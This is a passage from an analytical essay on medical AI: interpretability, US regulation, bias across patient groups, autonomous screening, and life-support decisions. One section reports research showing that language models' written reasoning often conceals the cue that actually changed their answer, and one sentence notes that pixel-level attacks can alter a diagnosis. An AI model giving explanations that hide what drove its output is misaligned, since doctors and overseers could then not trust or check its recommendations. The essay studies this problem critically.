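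The first premise matters only if people who can follow a model will notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this in experiments with about 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a small model worked were better at predicting its estimates but worse at correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. Doctors know far more about medicine than these participants knew about apartments, so the result may not carry over. Still, developers of interpretable medical models should test whether doctors catch more errors with them.

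### Is tested accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. He adds that plausible theories about how treatments work have often turned out to be wrong. In his view, the case for using a treatment rests on evidence that it works, so it would be a mistake to give up an AI system's accuracy for the sake of an explanation. He would restrict each system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be reliable.

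A trial in heart attack survivors shows that a good explanation can mislead doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress them, but in results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking either of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

That example also shows the main weakness in London's comparison. The trial revealed the drugs' harm because it counted deaths, whereas developers have tested most medical AI only on past records. The pneumonia model would have passed such a test, because those records contained the same misleading pattern about asthma. It correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and would have become dangerous only when doctors used it to change that care.

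London could reply that this is a reason to run better trials, not to insist on interpretability, and a large enough trial would reveal the problem. But some errors affect too few people for a trial to find. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate in some group of patients is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases from that group without an error. If the group makes up 1% of patients, they would have to test about 300,000 people, while someone reading an interpretable model might spot the same problem in an afternoon.

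A neural network also differs from aspirin in that its accuracy may drop when a hospital buys a new scanner, while an aspirin tablet contains the same drug in every hospital. Anyone who relies on a network's tested accuracy therefore has to keep testing it.

### Do explanations make doctors more careful?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam agree with Rudin about post-hoc explanations and with London about the remedy. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they argue that these explanations can describe how a model behaves in general but are unreliable for individual decisions. People also tend to assume that the model had a sensible reason when the explanation doesn't show one. A doctor who sees a heat map highlight a lung with pneumonia will probably assume that the network recognised the pneumonia, so the map makes her more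 confident without giving her a good reason to be. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather rely on thorough validation and leave explanations to developers and auditors looking for faults.

Some heat maps are even less trustworthy than this. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned numbers in trained networks with random ones, erasing what the networks had learned. Some heat-map methods still produced nearly the same maps. With other methods the maps did change, so the result is an argument only against the methods that failed the test.

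The best experiment on whether explanations protect patients is a randomised study that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an AI model, which was either sound or deliberately biased. One biased version favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the predictions. For the biased versions, these could highlight irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as bone.

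Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. The sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. Heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, but their true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

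This is fairly strong evidence that heat maps are not an adequate safeguard against a biased model. The clinicians answered online, without a patient deteriorating in front of them, so time pressure is not an obvious explanation. Two thirds did not know that AI models could be biased in this way, so some training might help. But the study didn't test an interpretable model, so it supports Rudin's second premise and doesn't contradict her conclusion.

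### Can a language model explain itself?

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which look much more like a colleague's explanation than a heat map does. But the model may have reached that answer in a different way from the one it describes.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a clinic, the hint might be the words "probably reflux" in a referral letter. If those words changed the model's diagnosis, a doctor reading its reasoning might see only a careful discussion of the symptoms.

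Matton and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested whether a model's explanations matched what influenced its answers to medical exam questions. They changed individual facts about the patient, measured how much each change affected the answer, and compared the results with the facts the model had cited as important. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had mattered.

Other work suggests that these results don't apply to every kind of reasoning. In August 2025 the evaluation group METR repeated the hint experiment with hints so complicated that models could use them only by working through them in writing. The models almost always revealed that they had used the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to a long dose calculation than to a quick impression of how ill someone is. These experiments all used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages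 may not hold for current ones.

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its recommendation, as long as a doctor can check its claims. If a model writes that a patient's potassium is normal, the doctor can look up the result. This check protects against false statements, but not against what the explanation leaves out.

### What are the reasons for?

The dispute between Rudin and London is easier to resolve for one purpose at a time. People want interpretability for at least four purposes: to catch errors, inform consent, challenge decisions and learn from failure.

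Testing can often replace interpretability as a way to catch errors. If a trial shows that an eye-screening program misses one case in eight, a clinic can decide whether that is acceptable without knowing how the program works. Testing can't show which patients the program got wrong, but current explanations are poor at that too. Interpretability has a clearer advantage when errors are too rare for any feasible trial to find.

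Whether patients can give informed consent when the AI is opaque is more disputed. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* (Khan and Ewuoso, 2024) argues that clinicians can't share information they don't have, so opaque AI leaves patients unable to make informed decisions. In its example, if an AI system recommended a blood transfusion, a Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids transfusions, would want to know which values the system took into account.

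The patient in this example needs to know what the treatment involves, how likely it is to work and what the alternatives are. A doctor can answer all of that without tracing the network's calculation, just as she can with aspirin. He also needs to know what the system was designed to achieve, for example that it was built only to maximise survival and took no account of his faith. Testing won't reveal that, but the developer can disclose it. Mishra also argues that shared decisions do not require explanations from the model. That seems right for most treatments, provided someone tells the patient what the system was designed to achieve.

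Challenging a decision is harder without reasons. If a program refuses someone a specialist appointment, knowing that it is right 98% of the time doesn't help them, because they may be among the other 2%. But often they don't need the program's reasons, because a doctor can look at the case afresh. In Texas, AI approved 62% of requests in WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which private companies help decide whether to authorise certain treatments. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests. This means the clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The fresh decision clearly made a large difference, though some of these may have been unclear cases that the AI was right to pass on.

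Having a doctor decide a case afresh works less well when patients compete for something scarce. If an opaque model ranks people waiting for a liver, a doctor can't move one patient up without moving others down, and can't apply the same standard to everyone without knowing which standard the model used. An interpretable model would solve this problem, but better accuracy alone would not.

After a death, investigators want to know whether the same fault threatens other patients. If the hospital has kept an opaque system's inputs and outputs, they can learn a lot by changing one input at a time and running the system again. Post-hoc explanations can also provide leads. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Explanations helped them find out what was wrong: the networks relied partly on features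 such as text markers at the edge of the image.

Khan and Ewuoso also worry that nobody can be held responsible for an opaque system's mistakes. But where a manufacturer accepts liability, as the maker of IDx-DR does, a patient could in principle be compensated before anyone knew why the software had failed.

So opacity alone is a weak reason for a no-go zone. It should matter little for an insulin pump, which produces evidence about its own accuracy every few minutes, and much more for software that chooses chemotherapy for a rare childhood cancer. There might be only a few hundred patients a year, and it could take five years to learn whether the choices were good. That use would be a provisional no-go zone until trial results or an interpretable model became available. Where an interpretable model already performs as well as an opaque one, the regulator could require the interpretable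 model and allow the use.

### What American rules ask developers to show

US law makes a similar trade between review and testing. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the professional can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation and so does not rely primarily on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets this.

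The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits, what data it needs, how they built it and how well it performed in studies. The software should also point out anything missing or unusual in the patient's data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, so an opaque model can meet them. The FDA says it helps to show how the logic applied to the patient, but it does not ask for a model that a doctor could work through by hand.

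The FDA also doesn't consider software for critical, urgent decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. Under the guidance, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can be exempt, but software that predicts that risk for the next 24 hours can't. According to the National Law Review, earlier guidance had treated urgency mainly under the third criterion, which concerns whether software only supports a professional's judgement. The new placement makes more sense, since even a clear recommendation can arrive too late for anyone to check it.

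Software that fails the test is still allowed, but it counts as a medical device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Software that acts alone can't use the exemption, because no professional reviews its recommendations. In effect, the law follows London's view for autonomous systems and relies on the clinician's judgement for exempt ones. The *JAMA* study casts doubt on relying on that judgement, since clinicians who had explanations and enough time still followed a biased model.

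A second set of rules concerned software inside electronic health records. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record systems have had to disclose 31 facts about the predictive tools they supply, such as sepsis alerts. These facts include each tool's funding, training data, performance and known risks. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosure to a nutrition label.

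On October 26, 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised the HTI-5 rule, which ends this duty on December 28. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification requirements and removed only 14, but it went ahead with its proposed change on AI disclosure.

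Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for the change, which were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance was discouraging investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the change, and some commenters replied that the main readers of the disclosures were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

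The commenters have the better argument. Doctors could not learn from the 31 facts why an alert had gone off for a particular patient, so it is unsurprising that few read them. But the facts were useful for testing, because a hospital could compare the developer's figures with its own. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic in 2021, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and was much less accurate than Epic had reported. Anyone who thinks testing can replace interpretability should want hospitals to have these 31 facts.

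HTI-5 won't end all of this disclosure. Developers who want the FDA exemption still have a reason to describe their data and studies, although the guidance isn't binding and the FDA doesn't review exempt software before it goes on sale. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their contracts and to ask for them again whenever the developer updates a model. A large academic hospital can probably insist on that, but a small rural one may have to accept the vendor's terms.

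## Who would bear the errors?

An average error rate can mislead even a hospital that tests its software carefully. Suppose a developer tests a screening program on 200 people who have the disease, about as many as in the main trial of IDx-DR. The program misses 4% of patients from the ethnic majority and 30% of patients from a minority that makes up one patient in 20. The trial should record about eight misses among 190 majority patients and three among ten minority patients, so the developer can report an overall sensitivity of about 95%.

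Ten patients are too few to reveal the problem. Three misses in ten are compatible with a true miss rate from 7% to 65%, and the program would have a 15% chance of missing at most one of the ten, which would look unremarkable. With 40 minority patients who have the disease, the trial would have about a 95% chance of establishing that the program misses more than 10% of such patients.

Showing that a program is safe for a group takes more patients. If the true miss rate were 4%, the developer would need about 150 minority patients with the disease to have a good chance of showing that the rate is below 10%. Ordinary recruitment would have to enroll about 3,000 people with the disease to find them, so deliberately recruiting from the group is much cheaper.

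### How errors become uneven

The simplest cause of unequal errors is too few training examples from some group. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested three skin-disease algorithms on photographs of varied skin tones and found that they did worse on dark skin. Further training on varied photographs closed the gap, so a no-go zone set because of this problem should be provisional.

More data doesn't help if the model learns to predict the wrong thing. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their need for care. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software ranked them lower even though it did not use race.

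Among patients whose scores automatically qualified them for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs about equally well for both races, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the bias. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to make it predict a combination of health and cost instead, which reduced the bias by 84%.

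Measuring devices can also be biased. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can affect the reading. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) studied hospital patients whose oximeters showed an acceptable 92% to 96%. Blood samples showed that the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. Software that used the oximeter to decide how much oxygen to give would give too little to a larger share of Black patients than White patients, and a developer who checked the software against oximeter readings would not detect the error.

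The last mechanism starts after launch, when the software's decisions affect the data it is later trained on. Suppose two groups of 10,000 patients each include 100 people with a certain cancer. The software refers 90 of them in the first group and 60 in the second, and nobody finds the others that year. The cancer now looks a third rarer in the second group's records, so retraining the software on these records will make it refer even fewer of those patients. If doctors also refer patients on their own judgement, some of the missed cancers will still be recorded. If they don't, a clinic could look for missed cancers by giving appointments to a random sample of the patients the software turns away.

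### What changes when no clinician is involved

A nurse who sees a breathless patient with a reassuring oximeter reading can order a blood test. Software acting alone will order one only if its developer foresaw the problem. But in the programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions and still undid only a small part of the software's bias.

Clinicians also have biases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of emergency patients with abdominal pain and similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. A regulator should therefore compare an autonomous system with the care each group gets now, which may already be unequal.

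Equal error rates can still cause unequal harm, because the chance of correcting an error in time depends on access to care. Suppose software misses 5% of cases of a disease in each of two towns. In the first town, people see doctors often, and the doctors catch 80% of the missed cases in time to prevent harm. In the second, doctors are scarce and catch only 20% in time. The missed cases therefore lead to harm for 1% of people with the disease in the first town and 4% in the second.

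Some patients may also struggle to use the system. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, asked 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom identified with a minority or marginalised group, about medical AI. The participants discussed DAISY, a prototype that collects emergency patients' symptoms on a tablet and suggests what to do. A practitioner then approves or rejects its findings. Participants worried that language, disability or unfamiliarity with technology would exclude people. If DAISY acted alone, patients who had described their symptoms badly would have no practitioner to ask them again.

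### Do language models treat patients differently?

In the largest study of this question, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details but different patient backgrounds, and the models made more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income patients.

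UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ patients. They recommended mental health assessments roughly six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Changing the prompt reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases.

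Some of these differences might be defensible. A doctor may reasonably admit a homeless patient whom she would otherwise send home to recover. It is much harder to think of a medical reason why income should determine who gets a scan.

Newer results on race are more encouraging. In November 2026, Young and Matthews published tests of 17 models, some in several configurations. The main test used 50 pain cases written by a clinician, with the patient's race and sex either stated or implied by a name. The largest difference in pain ratings between any group and White men was 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests across the whole study. A few were significant when they corrected within each model separately, and all of those favoured Black patients.

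The opioid results are less certain. More than half of the configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, which left little room for differences to appear. In a smaller test with six cases, the researchers could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race. Configurations recommended the high opioid dose for White men in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses. One model recommended that dose about 25 percentage points more often when a different provider ran it with different settings, so a regulator cannot assume an audit of one configuration applies to another.

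Other recent tests also found small effects or none. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care on ChatGPT Health's triage advice, though their data could not rule out differences large enough to matter. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's prognoses from dental X-rays better than men's by about 4% of one step on a five-step scale, which is statistically detectable but probably too small to matter.

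Triage audits can produce more alarming figures, which are hard to interpret without knowing how often a model changes its answer when nothing about the patient changes. Young and Matthews say that in their earlier audit, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), five models changed their answers in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases when only the patient's gender was changed. In *Instability Floors* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues ran a clinical agent ten times on identical cases, and its action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

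Random variation in a model's answers can also hide a real bias. Suppose a model recommends an opioid in 50% of runs if a patient is White and 40% if the same patient is Black. If each version is run once, the two answers will differ 50% of the time. But two runs of the White version also differ 50% of the time, and two runs of the Black version differ 48% of the time, for an average of 49%. The ten-point gap in recommendations therefore raises the rate of changed answers by only one point. In general, the increase is the square of the gap (here 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). An auditor therefore has to check which patients the changes favour, not just count the changes.

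Bias can also enter through clinicians' notes. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. The wording varied while the clinical facts stayed the same. One version said that a patient still had severe pain, and another said that he "is insisting" on it. A single stigmatising sentence shifted the models towards less intensive care, and more sentences shifted them further. The wording had a far larger effect than the patient's stated race, age or gender.

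Huang and colleagues scored the most intensive option as the best, which is questionable for opioid doses. But the result matters because clinicians don't write about all patients in the same way. Sun and colleagues (2022) found that Black patients at a Chicago medical centre had 2.5 times White patients' odds of having a negative description in their records. A model could therefore treat Black patients worse even if their notes never mentioned race, and an audit that only swapped racial labels would not detect this. Longer reasoning reduced the effect of the wording but did not remove it, and having the models first rewrite the notes in neutral language helped even less.

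These studies suggest that stating a patient's race now changes models' advice less than it used to, at least in short written cases. They are much less reassuring about software that reads years of real notes and acts on them without human oversight.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

A program that shows no bias by one measure may show a large bias by another. Suppose a program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 200 people have the disease. The program correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 80 healthy people, so 69% of the people it flags are ill. In the second group, only 50 people have the disease. The program correctly flags 45 of them and wrongly flags 95 healthy people, so 32% of the people it flags are ill.

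The program is fair in the sense that ill people in both groups have the same chance of being found, and healthy people the same chance of a false alarm. It is unfair in the sense that a positive result means much less in the second group. No adjustment can remove both kinds of unfairness unless the program is perfect. If p is the share of people who have the disease, s the sensitivity and v the share of flagged people who are ill, then the share of healthy people wrongly flagged is

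s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p).

If p differs between the groups while s and v are the same, the share of healthy people wrongly flagged must differ. In this example, for a positive result to be equally meaningful in both groups while the test still finds 90% of cases, the test would have to wrongly flag only about 2% of healthy people in the second group, compared with 10% in the first.

A regulator therefore has to decide which errors matter most for the particular use. For eye screening, it makes sense to insist on similar sensitivity across patient groups, because someone whose case is missed can lose their sight, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. For software that starts a toxic treatment, it matters more that the people it selects are really ill.

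Equality is also a poor target by itself, because a developer could achieve it by making the program worse for the majority. It would be better to set a minimum standard for every group, such as a sensitivity of 85%. If the developer hasn't shown that the program meets that standard for a group, a clinician would decide for patients in that group. But those patients would have to wait while everyone else got an immediate answer.

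### Forbidding AI can widen the gap too

That wait can be so long that many patients never get the test. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes to either an autonomous AI eye exam during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, all of the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the referral group. Most of this difference comes from doing the exam during the visit, which is possible because the AI exam doesn't need a specialist. In the AI group, 64% of those with a positive result went on to see an eye specialist.

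Researchers at Johns Hopkins Medicine (2024) found a similar pattern in ordinary care. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of Black patients with diabetes who had their yearly eye test rose by 12.2 percentage points at clinics that introduced autonomous AI, and fell by 0.6 points at clinics that did not. The clinics weren't chosen at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Abràmoff, whose company makes the software, co-wrote both studies.

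In a randomised trial in Rwanda, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) tested whether patients were more likely to see a specialist if they got their results sooner. Among 275 people who needed a specialist, 51.5% went when AI gave them the result immediately, compared with 39.6% when a human grader's result reached them three to five days later. The difference only just reached statistical significance. None of these three studies measured whether patients kept their sight, but patients can't benefit from treatment if they are never diagnosed.

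The case for autonomous AI is easiest to see where specialists are scarcest. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe three uses in sub-Saharan Africa:

- In Tanzania, software reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in places with no trained reader. In an early study, it scored a patient with tuberculosis above one without it 84% of the time.
- In Zambia, AI screens for diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis.
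- In Ghana, chatbots on mobile phones advise people on whether to seek care, with no clinician involved.

Brown and Yamoah accept that the shortage of clinicians is a good reason to use AI, but they object that patients often don't know that software has made the decision and have no way to challenge it. They propose that patients be told this in plain language and given an explanation they can understand, and that every system let a patient or clinician ask for human review before anyone acts on the result. They base their account on published studies and policies, not on interviews with patients, so it is unclear how many patients already know when software has made a decision.

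Telling patients should take little effort, and there seems to be no good argument against it. The right to human review is harder to provide where nobody is available to do the review. It is valuable if a radiologist in the capital can look at the X-ray the same day. But a patient with tuberculosis could infect others during a month's wait, so it would be better to start the confirmatory test at once. Patients whom the software wrongly clears have the most to gain from a review but the least reason to ask for one. A health worker could help by telling everyone with a negative result to come back if the cough continues. Brown and Yamoah themselves say that researchers still need to find out whether human review is feasible in clinics with few resources.

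### Should the limit depend on the clinic?

Suppose a city and a rural district each have 1,000 people to screen for tuberculosis, and 50 in each group have it. In the city, radiologists would find 45 cases and the software alone would find 40. The district has no radiologist, so without the software only ten cases would be found, through symptoms. The software would find 35 there, fewer than in the city because its developer had little data from similar patients.

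| Rule | City | District | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid autonomous reading everywhere | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Allow it everywhere | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Forbid it only in the city | 45 | 35 | 80 |

On these numbers, the limit should clearly differ by place, even though the software is less accurate where it would be allowed. A uniform ban would leave the district finding 20% of its cases instead of 70%, which is a worse inequality than the gap in accuracy. Some people will still object that this accepts worse care for those who already have less. Their objection is stronger over the long run, because a health ministry might stop trying to train radiologists once software has made the shortage tolerable.

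The software could also be worse than nothing. If it found only six of the district's 50 cases and reassured the other 44 people, some of them might stop seeking care that would have led to a diagnosis, and the district could find fewer than the ten cases it would have found without the software. Even 35 correct results would help little if patients can't reach a laboratory or get the drugs. The regulator should therefore ask for tests on local patients and a working route to treatment before allowing the software to act alone.

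A shortage of clinicians makes autonomous screening valuable, but it also makes autonomous treatment more dangerous when the treatment can cause sudden harm. Screening for tuberculosis mostly leads to another test, whereas software that started chemotherapy in a clinic with no doctor would expose patients to side effects that nobody nearby could treat.

If the limit varies, it should depend on whether a qualified person could review the case in time, not on whether the clinic is urban or rural, because some city neighbourhoods have few doctors and some remote clinics can reliably reach a specialist. The regulator would also have to judge what staffing is feasible. Otherwise, a city hospital could qualify to have AI read scans alone by dismissing its radiologists.

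## Which decisions should stay with people however accurate the machine is?

If software made fewer mistakes than every clinician, for every group of patients, it would matter less how clinics are staffed, how often people catch the software's errors, and whether those errors are more common in some groups than others. Most no-go zones would then only keep people from better care. The only ones that could still be justified are those meant to apply however accurate the software is.

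Verdicchio and Perin examine four arguments against full automation in medicine and find two of them inconclusive. One is that software learns from data that people have collected and labelled imperfectly, but this need not make it less accurate than professionals. The other is that medicine needs human creativity, but in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat a champion of the board game Go and made a move that nobody expected. They accept the remaining two arguments, that the software is opaque and that it is insecure, since an attacker can change a diagnosis by altering a few pixels of a scan.

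Security and opacity are good reasons for caution today, but neither justifies a permanent ban on AI acting alone. A hacked program makes errors, so a program that truly made fewer errors than clinicians would have to resist attack, and an interpretable model would not be opaque. The remaining argument is that every decision needs a responsible doctor. This is too broad, since it would rule out automatic defibrillators, but it is more plausible for withdrawing life support, detaining a psychiatric patient or choosing who gets an organ.

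### Withdrawing life support

Imagine a man who has been unconscious for two weeks after a brain haemorrhage. Software gives him a 4% chance of living independently again, and this figure is exactly right. One patient in his position would want to take the chance, while another would dread the likelier outcomes far more than death. The argument from values starts from this difference:

1. Whether to continue treatment depends on how much a small chance of recovery is worth, compared with the burdens of treatment and disability.
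2. Predicting the outcomes accurately does not determine how much they are worth.
3. That judgement belongs to the patient, or to people entitled to speak for him.

An accurate prognosis therefore cannot settle the decision. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, make a similar point about treatment that doctors call futile. Any cut-off, whether a 1% or a 0.1% chance of recovery, is arbitrary, and someone who will otherwise die can reasonably want treatment that will probably fail. They think that AI could improve prognoses and show families and doctors where they disagree about the facts, but that doctors or courts must keep final responsibility.

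Even the prognosis is hard to check. Ankerstjerne, Fenger and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care*, studied 694 patients at a Copenhagen hospital. Doctors withdrew life support from 124 of them, and 121 of those patients died within 30 days of admission. Many would probably have died anyway, but it is impossible to tell from the records who would have recovered with more treatment. Software trained on these records could predict that such patients never survive, and its predictions would then seem to come true. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced.

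A critic could reply that people handle these value judgements badly. *Influence of health insurance on withdrawal of life sustaining treatment* compared American trauma centres treating severe brain injuries. For two centres chosen at random, the odds of withdrawing life-sustaining treatment were typically about 50% higher at one than at the other, after adjustment for differences between patients and centres. Uninsured patients were also more likely than privately insured ones to have treatment withdrawn within three days. Patients' values are unlikely to explain all of this. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment and Hospice Referral* found that the odds of withdrawal were about half as high for Black patients as for White patients, though families' wishes may account for some of that gap.

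Software would be more consistent, but it could apply the wrong person's values every time. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, asked 36 intensive care doctors and trainees in Amsterdam to decide 25 invented cases. Their software uses these choices to tell a doctor what share of colleagues would continue treating a particular patient (9% in one example). That would give a doctor about to continue a good reason to think again. But if the software acted alone, it would impose the average view of 36 doctors. It takes account of whether the patient or family would find future disability acceptable, but the doctors' choices determine how much that counts.

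### Could software supply the patient's own values?

When a patient can't decide, a relative often acts as a surrogate and tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. According to Prince and colleagues, surrogates get this wrong in a third to a half of cases. If software could predict the patient's choice more accurately, it might be used to estimate the patient's values as well as the prognosis.

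*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of predicting a patient's wishes to 2007 and credits the first formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They proposed surveying large numbers of people about hypothetical illnesses, then using characteristics such as age and religion to predict what a patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working version based on machine learning, which used data from 1,811 Swiss adults. It predicted whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It was right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than their partners were, but still wrong for about three people in ten. The accuracy figure also counts letting someone die who wanted to live the same as resuscitating someone who did not want it.

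Critics objected that such a predictor treats a patient as a typical member of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed training a language model on the patient's own writing. In a 2026 reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, they accept that nobody has yet completed and tested their design. They intend it mainly to inform surrogates and clinicians, not to decide alone.

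Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, thinks even this role is a mistake. If a patient's emails reveal what he wanted, his family should read them, because training a model on them discards the date, the recipient and whether he was joking. If the emails don't reveal it, the model will substitute what people in general tend to say, perhaps in the patient's own style. She proposes software that finds relevant passages and shows them word for word, so that relatives and clinicians can judge them.

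An example from the 2026 reply supports Marchegiani's argument. The predictor cites an old email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to live like his friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. The prediction rests almost entirely on that email. But her argument is weaker when a patient has left hundreds of remarks about pain, independence and family, none of which settles the question. A model might weigh these better than an exhausted daughter could. Researchers could test this by asking people who can still answer, though *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often contain too little about what marginalised patients want.

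*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what a patient would have chosen from the moral claim that this choice should govern, and even a perfect prediction would settle only the factual question. The moral claim is usually easy to accept. It is much harder to accept when a woman who always said she would refuse treatment if she developed dementia now has dementia, seems happy and catches pneumonia. The software may be right about what she used to want, but someone still has to decide whether to withhold treatment that could save her life. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable over time, so such changes may be common.

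The best objection to permanently barring machines from some decisions is that a patient might consent to a machine deciding. While healthy, she might instruct her hospital to follow a program's prediction of what she would want if she could no longer decide. She can already leave the decision to a husband who may well guess wrong, so it is hard to see how respect for her choices could justify refusing. It would be safer for software to draft her instructions while she can still correct them. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train a prototype to speak for them in this kind of planning. They found 86.7% agreement between participants and the prototype, and participants could object when they disagreed.

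A standing ban on AI deciding alone to withdraw life support is therefore justified, but only for patients who have not knowingly delegated the decision to software. Waiting a few hours for a doctor and the family rarely does much harm, although it can prolong treatment that the patient would not have wanted.

The ordinary risk criteria can, however, govern the prognosis. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, argue that doctors have a duty to consult a tool of proven accuracy, but not to defer to it. They are right about the decision as a whole. But if software estimated survival better than every doctor, letting doctors replace its estimate with their own would make the prognosis less accurate. A hospital could require doctors to use the software's estimate and still let them and the family decide what to do.

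### Detaining a psychiatric patient

Suppose software correctly estimates that 10% of a group of patients will seriously harm themselves or someone else within a month. Detaining the whole group would mean detaining nine people who would have harmed nobody for every one who would. Deciding whether that is acceptable takes a value judgment, however accurate the estimate is. But a legislature could make that judgment in advance by setting a risk threshold and letting software apply it, so the need for a value judgment does not by itself require a person to decide each case.

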